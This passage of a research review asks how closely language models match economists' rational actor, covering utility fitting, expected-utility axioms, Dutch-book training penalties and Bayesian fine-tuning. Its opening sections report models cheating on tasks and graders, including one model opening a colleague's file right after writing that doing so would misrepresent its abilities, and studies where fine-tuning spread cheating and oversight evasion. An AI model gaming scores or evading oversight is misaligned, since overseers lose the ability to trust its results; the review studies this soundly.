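A model that only maximized its score would cheat whenever it expected cheating to raise that score. Grok 4.7 comes fairly close to this, but Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every knowledge-work assignment and almost never at board games. Small changes in the setting also greatly changed how often models cheated. When Phan and colleagues moved Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 from Meta's own agent software to a general-purpose program, its average cheating rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. In a chess task, changing one sentence of the prompt made cheating much rarer.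 One stable goal can hardly account for such behavior, unless the changes also altered the models' estimates of whether they could cheat without penalty.

In one case, Claude Opus 5 didn't seem to be pursuing any settled plan. After the checking program had rejected seven of its protein designs, the model wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission because that would misrepresent its abilities, but its next action was to open the colleague's file.

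A high cheating rate doesn't prove that a model seeks reward, either. The prompt for the photograph task tells the agent to finish with the highest score it can, so an agent that reads the coordinates may be following its instructions too literally. Telling agents to do their own work often reduced cheating substantially but didn't eliminate it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more with that instruction.

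The newest figures come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched on December 1. Among other things, it measures how often agents exploit weaknesses in a task's objective or scoring instead of completing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also does private testing for AI companies.

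Reinforcement learning is standard at all of these companies, so it can't by itself explain why rates range from under 1% to over 60%. What developers reward, and what other training they add, must matter a great deal. Rates can also fall quickly from one model to the next. In the nine CheatBench categories that don't measure flattery, Claude Opus 5 averaged 49% and Claude Opus 5.5 about 11%. But a low rate may mean only that a model recognizes these particular traps. Phan and colleagues warn against reading a low score on their own test as proof of honesty.

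Greater ability seems to have the opposite effect. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways. In CheatBench, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three newer models did and were less likely to cheat when they found one.

### Does cheating spread?

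*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cheated more on other kinds of tasks after fine-tuning on examples of reward hacking. When the examples showed cheating that could do little harm, the model's rate of successful cheating on tasks with serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. When the examples involved no oversight, its rate of successful cheating on tasks that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. This looks more like a general disposition to cheat than a collection of tricks, although the tasks were artificial and similar in structure. The model learned from examples rather than reward, so the result shows how cheating spreads once a model has learned it, but not how often reward training teaches it.

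Højmark and colleagues found a similar link in a model that another group had trained to reward-hack. They measured how much more often the model wrote code in a given style when it believed the grader preferred that style. The gap was 33 percentage points in the original model, gpt-oss-120b, and 86 points in the version trained to hack. The gap changed much less in a second model, which had learned to hack less thoroughly.

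EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to teach other models to cheat through reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen 3 models learned very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for exploits. In separate fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's gpt-oss models extended cheating to new coding problems much more readily. Rewarding cheating therefore produces different results depending on the starting model, as the update rule would lead us to expect.

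### Wrong goals and plain inconsistency

Models also fail in ways that have nothing to do with cheating. If a model makes the same mistake every time, it may be pursuing the wrong goal. If its mistakes differ from one attempt to the next, it probably isn't pursuing any goal very effectively. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two with a standard formula from statistics:

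error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far a model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ when it repeats the same task. Hägele and colleagues use "incoherence" to mean the share of total error that comes from variance. Incoherence can rise even as a model improves. If a small model has an error of 10, with 6 from bias and 4 from variance, its incoherence is 40%. If a larger model has an error of 4, with 1 from bias and 3 from variance, its incoherence is 75%, even though its bias and variance are both lower.

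They gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from inconsistency. This held even when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so question difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were no more coherent, and sometimes less.

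In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. Greater size helped them learn where to go more than it helped them get there reliably, even though the researchers had trained them to imitate an optimizer.

These results count against the idea that language models become single-minded maximizers simply by getting bigger. But a model can behave inconsistently while pursuing a consistent goal, just as a weak chess player tries to win every game but loses in different ways. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance, so better error correction might make newer systems more coherent.

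More importantly, Hägele and colleagues chose tasks where they believed the training objective matched what people wanted. When it doesn't match, part of the bias comes from the objective itself, as when a model cheats on a badly scored task. A more capable model won't remove that part by pursuing the objective better. They worry that this bias will dominate as the other errors shrink.

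## How closely language models match the rational actor

Even when nobody knows what goal a language model pursues, economists can compare its choices with those of a rational actor. Researchers have been doing this since 2023. Some found that models choose more rationally than people, while others found that larger models make more of the mistakes people make. Much of the disagreement arises because the teams applied different standards of rationality, and because some of the models worked through each problem before answering while others replied at once.

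### Consistent spending

An early test used GARP, which requires only that a set of purchases could come from maximizing one utility function. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, 100 points to divide between two goods at random prices. They computed one CCEI from each set of 25 decisions and repeated this 100 times in each of four settings. Depending on the setting, the goods were two risky securities, money now and money in a month, money for the chooser and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes.

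GPT-3.5's average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four settings, according to Andrews. It outscored the people in a parallel experiment with 347 Americans.

This was an easy test in some ways. With only two goods, choices that are consistent in every pair can't form a longer contradictory cycle, and Andrews notes that there were also fairly few budgets. A chooser who always spends 50 points on each good would earn a perfect score, because this habit maximizes the product of the two quantities and so satisfies GARP at any prices. GPT-3.5's estimated preferences varied much less than people's, which is consistent with such a habit, but Chen and colleagues had also chosen a setting that made its answers nearly deterministic.

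GPT-3.5's consistency also depended on how the task was presented. Its score dropped significantly when Chen and colleagues gave prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", even though the budgets were the same. It also dropped when the model had to pick one of 11 listed bundles instead of naming its own. Telling the model to act as a woman, an elderly person or a college graduate made little difference. But Andrews cites later work in which giving models expert roles, such as economist or biotechnology expert, substantially reduced their compliance with GARP.

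### Ranking pet parrots and property rights

Later studies covered a much wider range of choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, in both orders, and asked which the model would prefer. They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, each outcome's utility has an average, μ, and a spread, σ:

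probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve is below z. If two outcomes have average utilities that differ by 1 and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose the better one about 76% of the time.

Larger models matched the rational actor more closely. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a preference cycle, compared with the 25% expected from flipping a coin for each pair.

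Mazeika and colleagues also compared the utility a model assigned to a lottery with the expected utility of its prizes. The gap shrank as models became more capable. This held even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, such as the chance of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election.

Other results matched the textbook model less closely. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their own highest-utility option only a little over 60% of the time. Larger models also discounted future money more hyperbolically, as people tend to. A hyperbolic discounter may plan to wait for a larger reward but then take a smaller one when it is about to become available, whereas the textbook agent sticks to its plan.

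*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models, including Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted its other choices with 94% accuracy on average. But the study reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behavior, which suggests that a model may rank an outcome highly without working harder to bring it about.

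Language models can state preferences without having to act on them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, and the training objectives didn't explain many of them.

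### A harder test of coherence

A utility function that fits past choices may still fail to predict slightly different ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the outcomes that Mazeika's team used and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better variations of each, giving 100 ladders of seven rungs. They compared every rung with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each.

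If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. On a ladder of successively better versions of A, the rate at which the model chooses A over B should therefore rise or stay level at each rung. If the rate ever falls, the model's preferences contradict one another. On average, the 16 model configurations passed this test for 59.5% of the pairings of a ladder with a statement B. When comparing two rungs directly, they chose the higher one 97% of the time, so they could identify which rungs were better.

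The test is strict, because one changed answer out of 20 can be enough to fail a whole ladder. Most of the curves did rise overall, as Mazeika's results suggested they would. The test is also lenient in that a flat line passes, so a model that picks the ladder's statement at every rung gets full marks without showing any sensitivity to the improvements. The table therefore also gives the percentage of curves with a statistically detectable trend. It covers the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with step-by-step reasoning both off and on.

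| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Detectable trend, reasoning off | Detectable trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% | 86% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% | 82% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% | 77% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% | 64% | 58% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 72% | 74% | 90% | 74% |
| GLM-4.5 | 80% | 71% | 79% | 76% |

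Reasoning raised the first measure in five of the six models, and by a lot in the GPT-5.4 family. But it lowered the second measure in all six, and Claude Opus 4.6 scores best on the first and worst on the second. Some of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from models making the same choice at every rung. This can be rational, since someone may prefer any version of A to B, but it makes the test easier to pass.

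Ajayi and colleagues also dispute the claim that coherence grows with scale, because GPT-5.4 Mini outperformed the full-size GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. But three model sizes from one company are weak evidence, and developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

The subject of the choice affected scores as much as the model did. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 56% to 90% on statements about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text, and people disagree far more about religion.

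### The axioms of expected utility

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms one at a time. For completeness, they asked models questions such as whether they would take $100 today or $105 tomorrow, then swapped the options and asked again. A model failed if it refused to choose or if its choice changed with the order. For transitivity, they looked for cycles in a model's preferences among three options. Across several model families, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. But the tests of continuity and independence told the models to maximize money, so good results on those two tests partly reflect instruction-following.

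More surprisingly, Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, was close to risk-neutral even without any such instruction. When Tak and colleagues offered it a choice between a sure sum and a gamble, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure sum. It also took the stated probabilities at face value and showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains.

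It was less rational in other tests. Given a choice between a bet with known even odds and one with unknown odds, it strongly preferred the known odds, as many people do. It put a lower price on an object when selling than when buying, whereas people usually do the opposite. It required less compensation for longer delays, although the larger Qwen3-8B didn't make this mistake. When prompted to act afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever the payoff.

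Qwen3-4B's written reasoning also raises doubts about whether these answers reveal preferences, because it reads more like an attempt to guess the expected answer than a choice between goods. Asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, the model wrote that it couldn't receive money and discussed at length what the user might be testing. It concluded that the correct answer was probably "Indifferent", but then answered that it preferred $30.

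### Labels, positions and irrelevant options

A rational actor's choice shouldn't depend on which option comes first. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested whether this holds for 12 models from Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic. The models chose between investment portfolios with given average returns and levels of risk, and had to answer immediately with a single letter.

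When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favored it. The models' rankings of three portfolios were also nearly always transitive, with scores from 86% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 100% for several others.

Features that shouldn't matter affected the models' choices. When Buchanan and Foster offered two identical portfolios labeled with letters, most of the models chose the same letter nearly every time, whereas a neutral chooser would pick each letter half the time. This doesn't lose the user money when the portfolios are identical, but it could matter when two different portfolios are almost equally attractive.

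Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both originals also changed how strongly models preferred one original to the other. On this test's index, a model scores 1 if the odds between the original two don't change and 0.5 if they triple. Scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for the smaller Llama 3.1. The models' ranking of the original two was more stable than how strongly they preferred one to the other, so here too the instability shows up mainly in close decisions.

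Buchanan and Foster also estimated each model's attitude to risk. They assumed that a portfolio with average return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, has the utility

μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

where a positive β means risk aversion. All 12 models were risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. Suppose one portfolio returns 8% with a standard deviation of 20%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. A model with β = 0.003 gives them utilities of about 6.6 and 7.9 and takes the riskier one. A model with β = 0.011 gives them about 2.9 and −3.1 and takes the safer one. Both models maximize expected utility, but clients who delegated the same decision to them would end up with different investments.

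The Qwen3 models from Alibaba among the 12 models were risk-averse when they had to answer immediately. In the experiments by Tak's team, the Qwen3 model that reasoned before answering was close to risk-neutral. The questions and model sizes differed, so this is only a hint that reasoning moves a model from risk aversion towards maximizing the average payoff.

### Reasoning models, conversational models and people

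*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) provides stronger evidence for this and is one of the most direct tests of Parkes and Wellman's comparison between machines and people. Ge and colleagues had 20 models choose between gambles. Seven were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, seven were open models, and six were snapshots of the open model Olmo 3 from partway through its training. The researchers also paid 360 people in the United States to choose between the same gambles.

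Ge and colleagues used only three pairs of gambles. They presented each pair as possible gains and as possible losses, in both orders, and with three different requests for an explanation. Sometimes they stated the probabilities, and sometimes they showed a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead. Each model answered each of the resulting 324 questions ten times.

They compared these answers with those of *economicus*, their name for an imaginary chooser that always takes the option with the higher average payoff. Their main measure was the correlation, across questions, between a model's rate of choosing an option and *economicus*'s choices. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

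Among the leading models, the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the payoff maximizer. The correlations for the conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were all below 0.5. People had a correlation of 0.14 with it. Neither group of models behaved much like people. The closest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of 0.42 with them.

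Reasoning models also gave nearly the same answers regardless of which option came first or whether the question was about gains or losses. Conversational models often changed their answers. People were steadier than conversational models in both respects, so a model that is easily swayed by how a question is presented is not necessarily more human-like.

Every leading model behaved less like the payoff maximizer when it was given a history of payoffs instead of stated probabilities. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed only a little, but the conversational models and most of the open models, including those trained to reason, changed dramatically. People became more like the payoff maximizer. Investors and shop owners usually have to learn the odds from experience, so the tests with stated probabilities probably exaggerate the models' advantage.

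### What the three gambles can show

The table shows the three pairs as gains. The last column adds a risk-averse chooser whose utility is the square root of the payoff.

| Option A | Option B | Average payoffs | Payoff maximizer | Risk-averse chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 | A | B |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 | A | B |
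| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 | B | B |

The risk-averse chooser maximizes expected utility perfectly but disagrees with the payoff maximizer on two of the three pairs. A low correlation therefore doesn't show that a chooser is irrational in the economist's usual sense. The 12 risk-averse models in Buchanan and Foster's study could also have low correlations without being irrational in that sense.

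Ge and colleagues modeled the pairs on classic problems from behavioral economics, and they acknowledge that this probably explains why people scored so low. Some of the mistakes are also small. Choosing the wrong option in the first pair loses an average of 0.36 out of 33, or about 1%, but that choice counts as much as any other in the correlation.

The study also treats the 360 people as a single chooser. If half of them always took the sure 3,500 and the other half always gambled, the group would look as if it chose at random, even though each person was perfectly consistent. This pooling affects the analysis of why people and machines differ. In one of the two formulas that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data, people had almost the same attitude to risk as GPT-5.1 but chose less decisively, especially between losses. In the other, people were extremely risk-averse. The study included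 too few gambles to determine which description is right.

The split between reasoning and conversational models is better supported, because it held when the prompt was reworded and appeared in both open and commercial models. The study therefore shows that some language models come very close to one strict version of the rational actor when they are given the odds. It provides much less evidence about how far people fall short of the looser version that economists usually mean.

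### Why larger models once looked more human

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 16 classic psychology questions, 100 times each. Six were about preferences and ten about beliefs.

One of the preference questions has two parts. In the first, you receive 1,000 and then choose between a 50% chance of another 1,000 and a sure 500. In the second, you receive 2,000 and then choose between a 50% chance of losing 1,000 and a sure loss of 500. Both times, the choice is between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Most people take the sure option in the first part and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues counted taking the sure option both times as rational.

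Newer and larger models answered preference questions less rationally. Claude 2 mostly gave the typical human answer on one of the six questions, Claude 3 Haiku on three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus on four. Across all the families, the fall in rational answers was statistically significant for both newer and larger models, but the rise in human-like answers was significant only for newer ones.

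The pattern reversed on belief questions, which test reasoning about probability and evidence. Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly right on two of the ten questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash on five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten. In a separate task, models had to forecast the next values of a random series. Smaller models expected recent highs and lows to persist for too long, as people do, while larger models were about right. But the larger models made the same mistake when they had to forecast five steps ahead instead of one.

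These results are compatible with those of Ge's team for two reasons. First, Bini's team began in 2023 and tested no reasoning models, so their finding that "advanced" models were more human-like comes from comparing newer conversational models with older ones. Second, Ge's team also found that larger models tended to be somewhat more human-like than smaller ones, as well as more like the payoff maximizer.

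The second reason is that the two studies set different kinds of problem. In Bini's preference question, both options have the same average payoff, so a model can't choose between them by calculating that average and has to rely on some attitude to risk. In each of Ge's questions, one option has the higher average payoff, and the study counts it as correct. This turns a question about preferences into one with a right answer, more like Bini's belief questions, so models that are good at calculation would do well on both sets.

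Most of these models are already old. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which Ajayi's team tested, are among the newest, but both predate the GPT-6 and Claude Fable models in the cheating tests. If reasoning training is what matters, newer models probably behave at least as much like the payoff maximizer on simple gambles as these do. It's harder to guess whether they have become more coherent about religion or personal freedom, where reasoning helped least.

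### What makes reasoning models different

Ge and colleagues looked for the cause of the difference between conversational and reasoning models by comparing open models that come in two versions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaves like the other conversational models, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the version trained for mathematics, behaves like the reasoning models. The two versions of Qwen3-30B and of Olmo-3-7B differ in the same way. They conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key factor, but this training could produce the difference in several ways.

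The simplest explanation for why reasoning helps models match the rational actor is that it improves their arithmetic. To find the higher average payoff, a model has to multiply and compare, and a reasoning model can do this before it answers. This explanation fits the finding that reasoning helps least in tasks with little to calculate, such as setting a price for an object or ranking statements about religion.

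Conversational models often chose less like a payoff maximizer when asked for a brief mathematical explanation than when asked for a single sentence. This seems to count against the idea that calculation brings models closer to the rational actor. But the prompt was for a choice plus an explanation, so the models may have chosen first and calculated afterwards.

Arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, though. A model could correctly calculate that the gamble in the second pair is worth 4,000 on average and still be risk-averse enough to prefer a sure 3,500.

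The missing step could come from the training text. Textbooks and exercises often treat the option with the highest expected value as the right answer, and Qwen3-4B did seem to treat the choice between $20 and $30 as having a right answer. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared training text also explains why different companies' models develop similar utilities as the models get larger.

The conversational and reasoning versions of a model were pretrained on much the same text, so the text alone can't explain why they differ. That text also includes decades of research on human mistakes. When Bini and colleagues gave models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told them to avoid those mistakes, rational answers fell by about 29% and human-like answers rose by about 20%. A step-by-step guide to calculating expected utility didn't help either, so access to the theory isn't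 enough to make a conversational model follow it.

Ajayi's team tested one model trained only on text, GLM-4.5 Base. Its choices usually moved in the right direction as the statements improved, but it passed the strict test for only 10% of the pairs, the lowest score of any model tested. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the team read the base model's probabilities directly instead of collecting its answers, and exact probabilities are more likely to dip slightly between rungs. Still, nobody had trained this model to choose rationally, and it shows only a rough tendency to do so.

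Reward-based training is the third possibility. A model rewarded for correct answers might have learned to maximize payoffs in a gamble too. Olmo 3 can be used to test this because its developers released snapshots from each stage of training. Ge and colleagues found that the reasoning and conversational versions already differed after the first stage, in which the models learned from example answers. The later stages, which used preference comparisons and then rewards for checkable answers, had no systematic effect.

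The conversational 7-billion-parameter version started as a copy of the reasoning version as it stood at the end of that first stage. Further training on conversational examples made its choices less decisive, so it seems to have acquired the tendency and then lost some of it.

This is evidence against reward being a necessary cause, at least in Olmo 3, but reward may still have contributed. When probabilities were stated, the reasoning version's choices after the first stage were already almost as decisive as the study could measure, so the reward stage had little room to show an effect. There was more room with histories of payoffs, and there the smaller reasoning version became much more decisive after the preference comparisons. Reward could also have had an indirect effect if the example answers came from other models that had learned to reason through rewards.

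The most likely explanation combines the first two. Training on worked solutions teaches a model to calculate and to treat a question about money and odds as an exercise whose answer is the expected value. If so, developers who wanted models to be better at mathematics would have made them payoff maximizers without intending to. The theory could still have influenced the models through the people who wrote the exercises. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on equally difficult mathematics, leaving every problem about expected value out of one copy's training, and then offer both the sure 3,500.

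## Training models to obey the axioms of rational choice

Training in mathematics may have made language models more like the rational actor by accident, but developers could also train for this resemblance on purpose. Andrews, an economist at MIT, proposes measuring how badly a model's answers violate the axioms of rational choice and penalizing the violations during training. Andrews reports no training experiments, but other researchers have tried a version of one of the proposed penalties, along with several related methods.

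### Checking answers without an answer key

Andrews builds on representation theorems, which prove that choices satisfy certain axioms if and only if some objective could explain them. Afriat's theorem about GARP is one example. So if a model's answers satisfy all the axioms, no further test of the same answers can show that they are irrational by that standard.

Developers can apply such a theorem just by comparing a model's answers with one another. They don't need to know the right answers, pay people to rate the model's answers, or decide what preferences the model should have.

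For beliefs, Andrews uses a theorem that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published in 1937, by which a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.6. A bettor splits a total stake of 1 equally between bets against each outcome, in effect selling two tickets that each pay 0.5 if their event happens. At the model's probabilities, each ticket sells for 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the bettor collects 0.6. Exactly one ticket pays out, which costs the bettor 0.5 and leaves a gain of 0.1 whatever the weather.

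The penalty is the largest gain that a bettor can guarantee in this way. If pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, xᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and bᵢ is the stake (negative for a bet against the event), the bettor gains

b₁(x₁ − p₁) + b₂(x₂ − p₂) + …

The bettor chooses the stakes that maximize the profit in the worst case. The absolute values of the stakes can sum to at most 1, because without this limit the bettor could double the gain by doubling every bet.

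Training would push this gain to zero. The model could achieve that by assigning probabilities of 0.5 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, but also by assigning 0.9 and 0.1, or 0 and 1. The penalty therefore makes the two probabilities sum to 1, but it gives the model no information about how likely rain is.

For choices from budgets, the penalty is 1 − CCEI, so a shopper with a score of 0.8 would receive a penalty of 0.2. Exact ties can hide a violation of GARP from the CCEI, but Andrews proves that suitably random prices make such ties practically impossible. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) raises other objections. Developers would have to choose how much weight to give the penalty, and studies of people have found that CCEI scores depend heavily on how the test is designed.

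A model could also have coherent beliefs and consistent tastes but fail to combine them. To detect this, Andrews uses a 2015 theorem by Echenique and Saito, which covers choosers who have one set of beliefs and one utility function and don't seek risk. Suppose a model buys tickets that each pay a dollar, some if it rains tomorrow and others if it stays dry. When rain tickets cost 1 token and dry tickets cost 2, it spends 10 tokens on 2 rain tickets and 4 dry ones. When the prices are reversed, it spends 7 tokens on 3 rain tickets and 1 dry one.

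These purchases satisfy GARP, because the first bundle would have cost 8 tokens in the second situation, which was more than the model had. But such a chooser would buy more of the ticket that costs twice as much only if that ticket were at least twice as likely to pay. The first purchase therefore implies that dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain, and the second implies that rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather.

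To measure the contradiction, Andrews multiplies the larger payoff in each comparison by a factor e and finds the largest e, called E, at which the contradiction disappears. In this example, the contradiction depends on 4 being more than 2 and 3 being more than 1. At e = 0.5, the 4 shrinks to 2 and is no longer the larger payoff, so E is 0.5 and the penalty, 1 − E, is also 0.5. Andrews found no earlier study that ran this kind of test on language models.

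### Training on the betting penalty

Language models could do much better on the penalty for beliefs. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, showed 15 models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. They asked each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user. In one case the answers were 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighboring ranges but 0.8167 for the two combined. A bettor who split a stake of 1 equally among the three could gain 0.011 for certain.

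The average guaranteed gain ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant remarks, including one about the user having had coffee that morning, made even GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, and some increased the gain about tenfold. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events at once, the incoherence nearly vanished. They suggest rewarding models for whole sets of related answers, so the models learn to consider related events even when a user asks about only one.

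In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained small models with a penalty of this kind. Copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B in a control group learned only to judge whether factual statements were true. The other copies also learned to reduce how much a bettor could gain by comparing their probabilities for a statement and its negation, or their answers to the same question in Russian and English. If a model assigns probabilities p and q to a statement and its negation, the bettor's guaranteed gain is |p + q − 1| / 2, or 0.1 in the rain example.

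On statements not used in training, the median gain from negations was 0.237 before training, 0.331 in the control group and 0.003 with the penalty. But two of the four runs with the penalty went wrong. Dragonevskiy found that models failed either by giving every statement a probability of 0.5 or by giving extreme, mutually consistent probabilities that had little to do with the truth. Both patterns avoid the penalty, just as 0.5 and 0.5 or 0 and 1 do in the rain example.

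Dragonevskiy then added a second penalty for answers that were far from the truth on statements known to be true or false. Over ten runs, the median gain from negations was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 in the control group, and accuracy on facts was slightly higher, at 85% against 83%. Eight of the ten runs avoided collapse. The truth penalty alone reduced the gain from negations to 0.118 but did not improve consistency between the two question formats, so much of the improvement came from the betting penalty.

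The method worked less reliably on a model with 7 billion parameters. The gain from negations fell to zero, but in one of four runs accuracy on facts dropped to 51%, about the same as guessing. Before the training, this model had also given most of its answers with near certainty, so some of its apparent coherence was probably overconfidence.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, penalized a different inconsistency, the drift in a model's probabilities as it repeatedly answers the same multiple-choice question. Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers. A coherent forecaster's probabilities shouldn't drift in a predictable direction, because a forecaster that expects to move from 0.6 to 0.7 should already be at 0.7. Fine-tuning with a penalty for drift reduced it substantially without lowering accuracy, and the penalty can be computed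 without knowing the correct answers.

### Training on examples of rational choice

Developers can also show a model examples of rational behavior instead of penalizing violations. Aguiar and Kashaev did this with Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts how quantities change over time. They simulated 50,000 consumers by drawing random bundles that used up the budget and keeping only those that did not violate GARP when combined with the consumer's earlier purchases. They then fine-tuned Chronos-2 on these purchases and tested it on the choices of 154 people in an experiment with three goods. Fine-tuning reduced its error by 31% for the next choice and by 17% to 18% over the next 5 to 15 choices, although only 20 of the people satisfied GARP.

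It isn't clear that GARP caused the improvement. Chronos-2 could also learn from the simulated purchases that people buy less of a good when its price rises and their budget stays the same, and it could have learned this from random bundles without the GARP check. Aguiar and Kashaev compared the fine-tuned model with the original and with random guesses, but not with a model trained on inconsistent shoppers. Chronos-2 also forecasts people's choices rather than making its own, so its better predictions don't show that it became a more rational agent.

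In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) compared language models with a program they wrote that used Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities in light of new evidence. Each acted as a booking assistant for simulated travelers. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the traveler wanted, so it could gradually work out how much the traveler cared about price, duration, stops and departure time. After five rounds, the program recommended the right flight 81% of the time.

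They trained one copy of each language model on the correct answers and another on the program's recommendations. The table shows how often each model recommended the right flight after five rounds. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
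| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The program's recommendations were often wrong, especially in the early rounds, but the models learned more from them than from the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues think training on the program's guesses taught the models to stay uncertain while they had little evidence. Both copies practiced the same task, so the comparison supports the premise that the choice of target matters, because a different target would have made the models less Bayesian.

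The improvement carried over to other tasks. On hotel recommendations, Gemma's accuracy was 37% before training, 53% after training on correct flight answers and 66% after training on the Bayesian program. On a web shopping task, the figures were 54%, 61% and 73%. The trained models' advantage over the original ones was less consistent with 500 human travelers. The original models did well with them from the start, probably because most people want cheap flights. Some people's choices also contradicted their stated preferences.

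Two of the researchers, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), suggest in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that models can absorb the core principles of Bayesian inference in this way. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested this on the trained Gemma models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. They estimated each model's beliefs about a traveler from its internal activity, then altered that activity to insert a different belief. If a model used the belief, its recommendation would change exactly when the Bayesian program's would. The model trained on the program passed this test 77% of the time, and the model trained on correct answers passed 52%, close to chance.

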